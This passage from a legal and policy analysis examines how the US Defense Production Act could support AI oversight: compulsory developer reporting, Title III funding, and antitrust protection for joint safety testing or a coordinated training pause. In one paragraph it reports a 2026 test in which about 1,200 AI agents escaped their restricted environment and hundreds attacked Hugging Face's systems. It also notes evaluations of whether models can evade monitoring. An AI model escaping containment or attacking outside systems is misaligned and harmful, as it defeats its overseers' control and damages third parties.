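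## Requiring AI developers to report to the government

The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act but never issued an order. The Commerce Department did use the Act in January 2024 to make frontier developers answer questions about their models. It relied on section 705, which lets the government demand information but not goods or services. A company can comply without changing its model or making any customer wait, so this power is much less intrusive than Title I. Few people doubt that the government can use section 705 to study an industry, but there is dispute over whether it can make AI developers report on safety indefinitely.

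### What section 705 allows

The power reaches "any person", so the government can question an individual engineer as well as a company. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president can use regulations, subpoenas or other means to:

- obtain information and require reports
- make people keep records
- inspect records, premises and property
- take sworn testimony.

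The President can require AI developers to report to the government as far as he considers it "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. Before an inquiry begins, an official must define its scope and purpose, and the government must confirm that no responsible agency already has adequate data.

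If someone ignores a subpoena, a court can order them to comply and punish further refusal as contempt. Wilfully refusing any demand under section 705 is also a crime. The maximum penalties are a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as for refusing a rated order. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, whose executives would probably worry more about prison. A proposal in Congress would raise the fine.

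A company can ask for its answers to stay confidential. Officials then can't publish or disclose them unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. This gives trade secrets fairly strong protection, but the section doesn't specify whether passing an answer to another agency counts as disclosure. The rule also can't stop a foreign government from stealing the answers, and a file describing how every leading developer guards its models would be an attractive target.

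The president can use section 705 while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If Congress lets the Act lapse on 11 December 2026, the government could argue that it can keep demanding information until December 2028. A company could reply that the sunset clause ends section 705 along with most of the Act. Even if the government won, it would have fewer reasons to demand information, because much less of the Act would be left to administer.

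### Ordinary surveys of industry

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security regularly uses section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence, often at the request of the Defense Department, Homeland Security or NASA. According to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), these surveys usually cover employment, supply chains, finances, production, research, investment and competition. Commerce adds a few questions specific to each industry. A survey of companies that make satellite parts, for example, might show that the only maker of a vital component is losing money. The government could then support that company before it closed.

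These surveys are compulsory, but the White House budget office has to approve them. The government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a form that doesn't display a valid approval number.

### What Biden's order required

On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023). The order used this term for large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the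 companies that would have to report.

Developers had to tell the government about:

- current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers look for flaws in a model, often by acting as an attacker would, and what the company had done in response.

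The tests of most interest concerned biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

Commerce was supposed to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report. Until it did, the order set these thresholds:

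| What someone had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second |

The thresholds for general models and clusters are roughly consistent with each other. If a cluster at the threshold averaged 40 per cent of its maximum speed, as in the earlier example of a Pentagon order, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days:

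10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

A smaller cluster can do the same amount of training if it runs for longer. The 60,000 accelerators in that example have a theoretical maximum of 6 × 10^19 operations a second, so on their own they would fall below the cluster threshold. But in 90 days they could train a model with 1.9 × 10^26 operations, which its developer would have to report.

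### The first reports and the proposed rule

Commerce sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline. According to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), the companies had committed to certain categories of safety test, but the government didn't yet have a common standard for them. Two developers could therefore test for the same danger in different ways and submit results that were not comparable. The answers are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much Commerce learned.

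In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have turned this single survey into a permanent system:

1. Every quarter, a company would notify Commerce if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months.
2. Commerce would send it detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
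3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.
4. If the company later had nothing to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The rule would have covered clusters spread across more than one data centre, but only if their connections were faster than 300 gigabits a second. Commerce planned a separate survey for biological models. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that their reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of full-time work for one person.

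Some supporters wanted Commerce to go further. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, Chaudhry (2024) asked Commerce to expand the quarterly reports, create a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, and set up a register of large collections of chips. The employee channel would have addressed a weakness of the proposal, which otherwise depended mostly on what companies chose to tell the government about themselves.

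Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule. Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026) notes that his administration then took a largely deregulatory approach to AI. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule only as a proposal. There is no public sign that Commerce has since adopted or formally withdrawn it.

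The revocation ended Biden's instruction to Commerce but didn't change section 705. Commerce still has the authority Obama delegated to it in 2012, so while the Act is in force, a president could restart the reports without asking Congress.

### Assessing an industry or regulating it

Opposition began before the first survey went out. Technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were trying to weaken the order that month, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). At a House hearing, a member from South Carolina asked what the reports had to do with defense production. The member called this use of the Act "executive overreach" and apparently illegal, and cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general arguing that Commerce lacked the authority for it. The member also objected that the country wasn't at war and that the new powers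 had no natural end because AI is here to stay.

Mehra makes the fullest legal case against the order. Mehra accepts that the words of section 705 are broad, but points out that a demand for information has to help enforce or administer the Act. On Mehra's reading, the Act exists to make sure that the country can get the goods and services it needs for its defence. AI wasn't in short supply, and reports on its possible harms seemed designed to inform future regulation instead. Mehra proposes that a president who wants reports from AI developers should have to show three things:

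- a concrete connection, or "nexus", between the order and national defence capabilities
- a specific, identifiable threat
- a tangible defence need that the demand would help to meet.

Mehra takes the idea of a nexus from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order Bill Clinton issued under a different law, on government procurement. The court held that the law's broad wording didn't let a president do whatever he thought beneficial, and it looked for a clear connection between the order and the law's purposes.

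Commerce defended the requirement by arguing that the military would increasingly depend on AI. Manufacturers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites and radar already used AI models, as did cybersecurity companies. The government therefore needed to know who was building the most capable models, whether they were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It would use this information to decide whether to encourage the development of certain models or invest in making them safer. Commerce also wanted to prepare the defence industry for attacks by enemies using AI.

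This argument is persuasive on the required connection to national defence, especially now. When Mehra wrote in January 2025, the military's dependence on frontier models was partly a prediction. By February 2026, the Pentagon depended on Claude in its classified systems. Studying whether the companies that make such models are reliable suppliers would be a fairly normal use of section 705.

The other two parts of Mehra's test are harder to find in the Act. Section 705 doesn't require a specific threat or a shortage, and one reason to survey an industry is to discover weaknesses before they cause a shortage. Section 4.2 of the order referred to the national defense and critical infrastructure, and most of the items it listed concerned security. It didn't mention the aims for which Mehra criticises the order, such as preventing discrimination and fraud.

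In its commentary on the dispute with Anthropic, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that Biden used the information power in Title VII, not the power in Title I to compel companies to fill orders. A court could accept this use of Title VII without accepting the use of Title I, because the government doesn't have to show that a safety report is a product a company already supplies. But this distinction doesn't answer the objection that Biden used the information power for the wrong purpose, and no court ruled on that objection before Trump revoked the order.

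The government's case also varies with the kind of information. The table gives an assessment of each kind.

| Information | How the government could use it under the Act | How well it fits a study of industry |
|---|---|---|
| Size and location of clusters | Find out how much compute the country has, or plan an allocation of it | Very well |
| Planned training runs | Judge whether defence companies will have the models they need | Well |
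| Security of model weights | Decide which models are secure enough to build into military equipment | Well |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Judge whether models are reliable, and prepare for attacks that use them | Less clearly |

Reports on computing clusters would be useful even to a government with no interest in AI safety. Commerce can't write a fair plan for allocating compute, for example, without knowing who has it. Tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons are harder to connect to what industry can produce, though the results would bear on homeland security.

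The government's public statements weakened its case. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies had to "meet that bar". The Bureau of Industry and Security said the reports would be vital for ensuring that these technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". Those sound like a regulator's aims, and the proposed rule couldn't achieve them because it contained no safety standard for a model to meet.

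Commerce's reasoning also has no obvious limit. If the government can demand any information that might help it decide whether to invest in an industry, it could demand regular safety reports from almost every manufacturer that sells to the military. The Act's text gives Commerce some support, since section 705 mentions regulations and reports and doesn't limit how often the government can ask for information. But a permanent duty to report looks more like regulation than an occasional survey does, and officials would have to show that they needed each new report to administer the Act.

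Mehra also suggests that the cost and political importance of the order might trigger the major questions doctrine. Commerce estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year, which makes the cost argument weak unless the reports also delayed new models. Mehra thinks the reports would slow American companies in a race with China, but the proposed rule let a company continue training while it answered.

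Mehra and Commerce disagree less than they seem to in some ways. Mehra thinks courts would probably let a president make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which overlaps with what Biden's order required. Mehra would even let the president require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks. That would demand much more than a report, and section 705 couldn't support it because it doesn't let the government dictate how a company trains a model.

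### What reports can change

If a developer reported that its new model gives novices real help in making a biological weapon, Commerce could ask follow-up questions, and the government could prepare its defences or offer Title III money for better security. Officials might also use the report to persuade the company to wait, and Congress might use it to write a law. But section 705 doesn't let Commerce license the model, postpone its release, pause the next training run, or decide how safe a model has to be. The voluntary testing framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 doesn't require formal approval either, because the order expressly prohibits licensing requirements, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

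Reports may still affect what companies do, because a developer that has to describe its security to the government every three months has a reason to fix an embarrassing weakness before the next report. The proposed rule could also have given officials up to six months' notice of a large training run, and so time to prepare or to talk to the developer.

The reporting duty could also have discouraged testing. Until the government issued guidance on red-team tests, Biden's order required a company to report the results of any relevant tests "that the company has conducted", but didn't clearly require it to conduct any. A developer that never checked whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had no result to report, while a competitor that checked and found that its model could help would have had to report that. Section 705 lets the government obtain information and inspect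 property, but it is doubtful that this includes making a company run new experiments. The government could try to inspect the model and test it itself, though nobody has established that "inspection" covers such testing.

### Why the 10^26 threshold may miss capable models

When Commerce published its proposal in September 2024, the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of all or nearly all models in use, and was meant to cover the next generation. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, were trained with less compute than the threshold, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid improvement in training methods.

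In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the first commenter reports that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, such as *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's system rewards good results. Commerce's proposed rule also counted these stages, so the difference doesn't come from leaving out part of the training. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more than 10^26 operations.

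If so, the proposed rule would still have applied to Anthropic, because a single training run above the threshold would have required it to notify Commerce. Commerce could then have asked about the company's dual-use foundation models, which the rule defined by size and abilities, not training compute. That might have let Commerce ask about the smaller models as well. But Commerce wrote that it intended the reports to cover models that met its technical conditions, so a company could have objected to questions about models that didn't. A developer with no run above 10^26 and no large cluster of its own would have had nothing to report, however capable its models were.

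A lower threshold would help for a while. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company has recommended 10^25 operations since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report. He accepted that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains models more efficiently. But the lower threshold would also cover older models, such as GPT-4, that are no longer near the frontier, and it would still become less effective as training methods improve. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, a run that took 3 × 10^26 operations would take only 10^26, and a rule that covers only runs above 10^26 would no longer apply to it.

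Regulators still use compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

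Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including tests of what the finished model can do and whether it can evade monitoring, with independent evaluators inside the companies. Section 705 doesn't mention compute, so Commerce could require advance notice above a compute threshold, then use test results to decide which finished models need fuller reports. Commerce would then depend even more on developers to run those tests, which section 705 may not let it require.

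## Paying for capacity and letting competitors cooperate

Section 705 may not let Commerce make a developer run a safety test, but the government could pay for one under Title III of the Act, or let rival developers design one together under section 708. Companies can decline either, so both avoid most of the legal disputes about compulsion. Their use depends on how much money Congress provides and whether the administration wants the companies to cooperate.

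### What Title III can pay for

Title III has four main tools. The conditions in the table come from *Expansion of Productive Capacity and Supply* (2023) and, for purchases and equipment, section 303, both in the U.S. Code. The AI examples are hypothetical.

| Tool | What the government does | Main condition | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Promises to repay a private lender if the borrower can't | The borrower can't otherwise get credit on reasonable terms, and puts up security worth at least 20 per cent of the loan | A new transformer factory |
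| Loan | Lends the money itself | Private lenders won't offer reasonable terms | A non-profit laboratory that tests models |
| Purchase, or commitment to purchase | Buys goods, or promises to buy them later, for its own use or for resale | The president makes three determinations about the need | Chips with better protection against theft |
| Government equipment | Installs machines it owns in a private plant | The president determines that this will aid the national defense | Government accelerators in a private data centre |

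A purchase commitment can change a company's plans at little public cost. Suppose a manufacturer would build a factory for large transformers if it were sure of selling 300 a year. The government promises to buy any of those 300 that go unsold each year, for up to ten years. If utilities and data centres buy 280 in a year, the government pays for the other 20 and can try to resell them.

Section 303 has the strictest approval process. The president must personally make the three determinations, about need, timing and cost, and notify two congressional committees of the shortfall. If total support for one shortfall would exceed $50 million, the government must wait 30 days after notifying the committees, and Congress must authorise the larger sum by law. That threshold is low for AI, since $50 million would buy roughly 1,100 Nvidia H100 accelerators at the price Berg and Ho used, about $45,000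 each.

But the president can waive these conditions during any national emergency that he or Congress has declared. The text doesn't require the emergency to be related to the shortfall. At least one declared emergency has been in force continuously since 1979, so in practice the president can waive the conditions whenever he chooses. The Congressional Research Service reports that presidents use the waiver fairly regularly. Joe Biden used it for supply chains in February 2023, and Trump used it for energy in April 2026. The waiver doesn't let the president spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated.

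### How much money there is

Congress pays for Title III mainly through the Defense Production Act Fund. Under the U.S. Code, the Fund can hold no more than $750 million at the end of a fiscal year, and any excess goes back to the Treasury. The cap excludes money that Congress added during the year and money the government has already committed, so it limits how much the government can save up rather than how much it can spend.

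Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, of which at least $18.8 billion was for chemicals, minerals, missiles and munitions.

The largest AI companies spend far more than this. Amazon told investors in February 2026 that it expected about $200 billion of capital spending that year, much of it for AI. At that rate, it would spend $750 million, the Fund's year-end cap, in less than a day and a half. Buying rather than renting the 60,000 accelerators in the earlier example of a Pentagon order would cost about $2.7 billion at the H100 price, more than three times the cap.

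Title III funding couldn't do much to speed up frontier AI by adding to what developers already spend. It could matter more where a small supplier is a bottleneck for a large industry, or where the public needs something that customers won't pay for.

### Electricity, chips and data centres

The energy determinations of April 2026 already cover some of what data centres need. One of them names transformers, transmission lines and conductors as essential to the national defense. The government can therefore support companies that make this equipment without arguing that AI is a defence matter.

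Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the administration has used $1 billion that Congress provided in July 2025. The Energy Department has set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. These total at most $592 million. More electricity could help data centres in those regions, but none of it is reserved for them.

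Officials announced some of these awards alongside Republican members of Congress who faced serious challengers in the November elections. This doesn't prove that politics decided the awards, since the projects also fit the administration's energy policy. But once a president has waived the determinations, officials have few legal criteria for choosing one project over another. Money for AI could go to well-connected companies in the same way.

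For chips, the main problems are geography and cost. Title III can support a factory in Arizona but not TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A factory for the most advanced chips costs more than $10 billion, so the government could do more with the Fund by supporting a smaller company that makes a scarce component or chemical for such factories.

Data centres are harder to justify under the ordinary test, because the president would have to determine that industry can't reasonably be expected to build them in time, and companies are already building them as fast as they can get power and equipment. He could more plausibly make that determination for a data centre secure enough to protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service. A developer pays for all of this security but bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it may spend too little.

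Installing government-owned equipment in private facilities might be the most useful tool for directing research. If the government put its own accelerators in a private data centre, it could reserve them for military work or safety testing, whereas a rated order gives it only temporary use of someone else's machines. The statute allows such equipment in "plants, factories, and other industrial facilities", and a data centre is arguably an industrial facility.

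Section 303 also covers moving new technology from commercial research to defence use, so the government could use it to pay a developer to adapt its model to military work. The government could also offer to pay for a retrained model, but that wouldn't have ended the dispute with Anthropic, because the company objected to how the model would be used, not to the price.

### Could the government buy a stake in a developer?

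In July 2025, MP Materials, an American company that mines rare earth elements, announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred shares, which would make the department its largest shareholder. According to the company's filings, the department relied on section 303. The purchase was eight times the $50 million threshold, so the department needed either a waiver or an act of Congress.

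The Congressional Research Service calls this kind of investment novel and notes that section 303 doesn't explicitly authorise it. The government can argue that the section lets the president "make provision" for "the development of production capabilities", and that a company can use money from selling new shares to build them. But the section describes purchases of industrial resources and critical technology items, and a share is neither. Congress also wrote detailed conditions for loans but none for shares. A company that wants the money has no reason to sue, so the courts may never settle the question.

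The same argument could support buying shares in an AI developer, since the president can designate frontier AI as a critical technology. But the leading developers can raise enormous sums from private investors, so without a waiver, the president would have trouble determining that they could meet national defense needs only if the government bought shares.

The stake would also be very small. If a developer were worth $500 billion, $750 million would buy 0.15 per cent of it, and a 10 per cent stake would cost $50 billion. A House bill would prohibit stakes of 15 per cent or more. A stake in a smaller developer would cost less, but that developer would be less likely to have the model the government wanted.

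An equity stake gives the government whatever rights the company agrees to sell, which might include votes or a board seat. Officials could use these to argue for slower training or better security. But the government would also make money if the company grew faster, which would give it a reason to be lenient when deciding whether a new model was safe to release.

### How section 708 protects companies that cooperate

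Section 708 offers companies legal protection instead of money, and it stays in force even if Congress lets most of the Act lapse on 11 December. Competitors need this protection because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, regardless of the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss.

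A voluntary agreement goes through these steps under the U.S. Code:

1. The president makes the required finding of a possible direct threat to the national defense. He can delegate this power to a Senate-confirmed official, who normally needs the Attorney General's approval before consulting companies.
2. Companies draft the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs. Representatives of the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also attend. The public can attend too, unless the meeting concerns secrets, and the government keeps a word-for-word transcript.
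3. The official sponsoring the agreement certifies that it is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
4. The companies carry out the agreement, with a federal employee at their meetings, and keep records that officials can inspect.
5. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The sponsor or the Attorney General can change or end it sooner.

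The Attorney General has to consult the FTC's chairman but can approve an agreement that the chairman opposes. Both then monitor how the companies carry it out.

A company in an approved agreement has a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases, including cases under similar state laws. It has to prove that it acted within the agreement's scope and followed the rules. The defence also fails if the government didn't actively supervise the agreement, or if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. Foreign competition law still applies, which matters to developers that sell models in Europe.

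*Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, found no published court decisions on what section 708 protects and no reports of an Attorney General rejecting a proposed agreement. The lack of reported rejections may be because agencies work out problems with the Justice Department before seeking final approval.

### What the government has used it for

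In August 2020, FEMA sponsored an agreement that let makers and distributors of medical supplies share information during the pandemic. In 2025, the Energy Department set up a consortium of nuclear fuel companies. According to Mondaq, the consortium's members can plan new capacity together at every stage, from mining uranium to reprocessing used fuel.

The munitions finding of June 2026 cited fragile supply chains and limited production capacity. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, as saying agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude". The subjects he had in mind were fairly ordinary: the workforce, engineering, materials, electronics and the process of certifying parts (Edwards, 2026, *Michael Cadenazzi*).

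All three precedents were meant to increase or secure supply. Until 2009, section 708 described voluntary agreements as a way to provide for defence through preparedness programmes and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Congress then replaced this with the simpler aim of helping "provide for the national defense". The new wording leaves room for an agreement that limits production for the sake of security, but there is no precedent for one.

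None of these findings covers AI, so an agreement between developers would need its own.

### Sharing information about attacks

Chinese companies have copied some of American models' abilities through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, testified that foreign models used to be 12 to 18 months behind American ones and that distillation had helped reduce the gap to between four and six months. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which reports his testimony, explains that developers would benefit from working together because each company sees only the attacks on its own models. If they shared account details, network addresses and suspicious patterns of requests, one company could block an attacker that another had already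 caught.

Meserole said the Forum's members had been cautious in discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, hadn't discussed how to counter it at all. Rivalry may also explain some of this caution, but section 708 would at least remove the legal reason for it.

This is the easiest of the three AI cases to connect to national defense. Preventing a foreign rival from copying models that the military uses is directly related to defense, and warning of cyberattacks helps protect critical infrastructure. A company could refuse to take part and keep its data private, but it would then miss other companies' warnings.

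Smaller companies could be left out of the agreement. The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no start-ups, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI isn't a member. Section 708 requires participants to be "reasonably representative" of their industry or part of it, but doesn't give every company a right to join. Leaving out small developers would weaken the agreement, because attackers could switch to their models.

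Agreements under Section 708 are slow to set up, and researchers who discover an attack may need to warn their counterparts within hours. An agreement could approve in advance a permanent channel for these warnings. But the statute requires a federal employee at "meetings", and it isn't clear whether a shared message channel counts as a meeting.

The Just Security article instead supports a bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which two senators and two representatives from both parties introduced in July 2026. The bill would protect companies that share information about listed AI dangers in good faith, without making them wait for an approved agreement. The article is not neutral, since its writers' institute advised the bill's sponsors. But the bill seems more suitable than section 708 for quick warnings and for start-ups that can't afford long legal reviews.

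### Designing common safety tests

Developers could also use a voluntary agreement to adopt a common safety test, which would make their results comparable. They might share the cost of a laboratory and let it examine their models before release. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing could reduce catastrophic risks but that companies may avoid it for fear of antitrust cases. In a later Lawfare article, Felstead suggests that the legal uncertainty is greatest when companies need access to each other's unreleased models or private research.

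The companies may not need section 708 to cooperate on safety. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law gives them more room for safety work than the debate suggests. One alternative, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason and limits the damages those ventures can owe. It gives less protection than section 708 but doesn't require the government to supervise the work.

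Just Security objects that this law generally depends on formal contracts, which don't suit fast-moving research well. That is a good reason not to rely on it for urgent warnings, but a shared laboratory would take months to build anyway, so writing a contract first would be a small burden. The availability of this alternative could make a section 708 agreement harder to approve, because the Attorney General has to find that nothing less harmful to competition would work.

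Whether the tests serve the national defense depends on what they measure. A test of whether a model can help terrorists make biological weapons concerns homeland security, and a test of whether it can attack the power grid concerns critical infrastructure. A test for biased hiring advice would be hard to connect to anything in the Act's definition of national defense.

Companies can legally refuse to take part, but they may not feel free to. Ten days after Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing, Commerce imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress interprets this as a message about how voluntary the programme really was. Just Security also mentions the government's concerns about the models' abilities, and those may simply have been the reason for the controls. Either way, a developer that refused to join a government-sponsored agreement would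 have to consider what else the government could do to it.

Common tests could also hurt small companies if the tests were expensive and large customers began to insist on them. Participants in the agreement could reduce this danger by publishing the tests, designing them with smaller developers, and applying them only to models with dangerous abilities. Title III could also help, because it allows loans to non-profit research corporations, and a shared laboratory might qualify as one.

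### Agreeing to slow down training

In July 2026 staff of several leading developers, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei then published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call the same day. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the essay's plan in three steps:

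- Independent evaluators work inside each company.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, which could cover the compute used in training or the use of AI to improve AI.
- Governments extend the limits to countries such as China.

The second step, unlike the first, requires an agreement between competitors. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, and mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote. Section 708 is existing law that could provide such a waiver, and some writers on AI safety have suggested using it for agreements between developers.

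Amodei announced in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that delays on its own doesn't need an antitrust defence. But if rivals responded with matching delays, a plaintiff might ask a court to infer that the companies had agreed to delay.

#### Why the companies would need protection

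*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that an agreement to stop developing products looks like a limit on output, which courts can condemn without hearing the companies' reasons. A safety justification may fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

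The antitrust risk depends on how companies arrange a pause. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, antitrust law poses little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still limits what the others can produce. If they promise each other to pause, the risk is much higher. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective are also the best evidence of an agreement.

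Suppose five developers agree not to start a training run above 10^27 operations until evaluators have cleared their previous models. Ordinary antitrust law would give them reason to keep their promises vague, but section 708 would give them reason to define the limit and the inspections as precisely as possible, because they would have to prove that their actions were within the agreement.

#### Whether slowing down serves the national defense

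Supporters could point to a July 2026 test in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restricted environment and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More capable models that behaved like this could threaten critical infrastructure. On this view, the government could reasonably find that the pace of development "may pose a direct threat" to the national defense.

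Opponents could reply that the military needs better models and that a pause would help China catch up. This is a serious drawback, though its size depends on the agreement. Amodei argues that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one would sacrifice little of the American lead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A short delay for testing would therefore be easier to justify than an indefinite halt.

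The legal argument for slowing training is stronger here than under the allocation power. The government would only have to show that the agreement helped provide for the national defense, not that a defence programme needed the compute. But the Attorney General would have to find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. Outside evaluators and separate delays by each company are obvious alternatives. The companies would have to show that none of them could reasonably wait while the others continued.

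#### Who might lose, and who objects

Some critics see the proposal as a way to protect the companies that are already ahead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, argues that pacing would create a cartel and that the accompanying regulation would burden new companies. It also claims that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic.

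Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to limit training could save its members billions of dollars and preserve their positions relative to one another. But a pact that bound only its members would give outsiders a chance to catch up. Smaller companies would be in more danger if cloud companies joined the agreement and refused to rent large amounts of compute to anyone outside it. The government could prohibit such refusals in the agreement. It could also exempt smaller training runs, though a small developer would still face the limit when it was ready to compete with the largest developers.

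Section 708 gives the government no power to make a company join an agreement, which would also make a pause fragile. If one leading developer stayed out, or left after a few months, the others would have less reason to continue the pause. An agreement under Section 708 can't bind Chinese developers either.

Altman has said OpenAI doesn't need an antitrust exemption to start working on safety, but others in the industry have sought one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Section 708 is narrower, since it protects only what an approved agreement covers and requires the government to supervise that agreement throughout.

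According to the headline, the Trump administration responded that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson couldn't block an agreement alone, but the Attorney General could. Section 708 protects only agreements that the president initiates, so the companies can lobby for one but can't start the process themselves.

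## What the courts and the Constitution would allow

Companies can turn down money or a voluntary agreement, so lawsuits over AI are more likely to concern the Act's compulsory powers. Courts have decided few cases about those powers, and most of those concerned who pays for the consequences of an order rather than how much the president can demand. So lawyers also have to rely on cases about other laws, including those over the 1952 steel seizure and Trump's tariffs.

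### How a challenge would run

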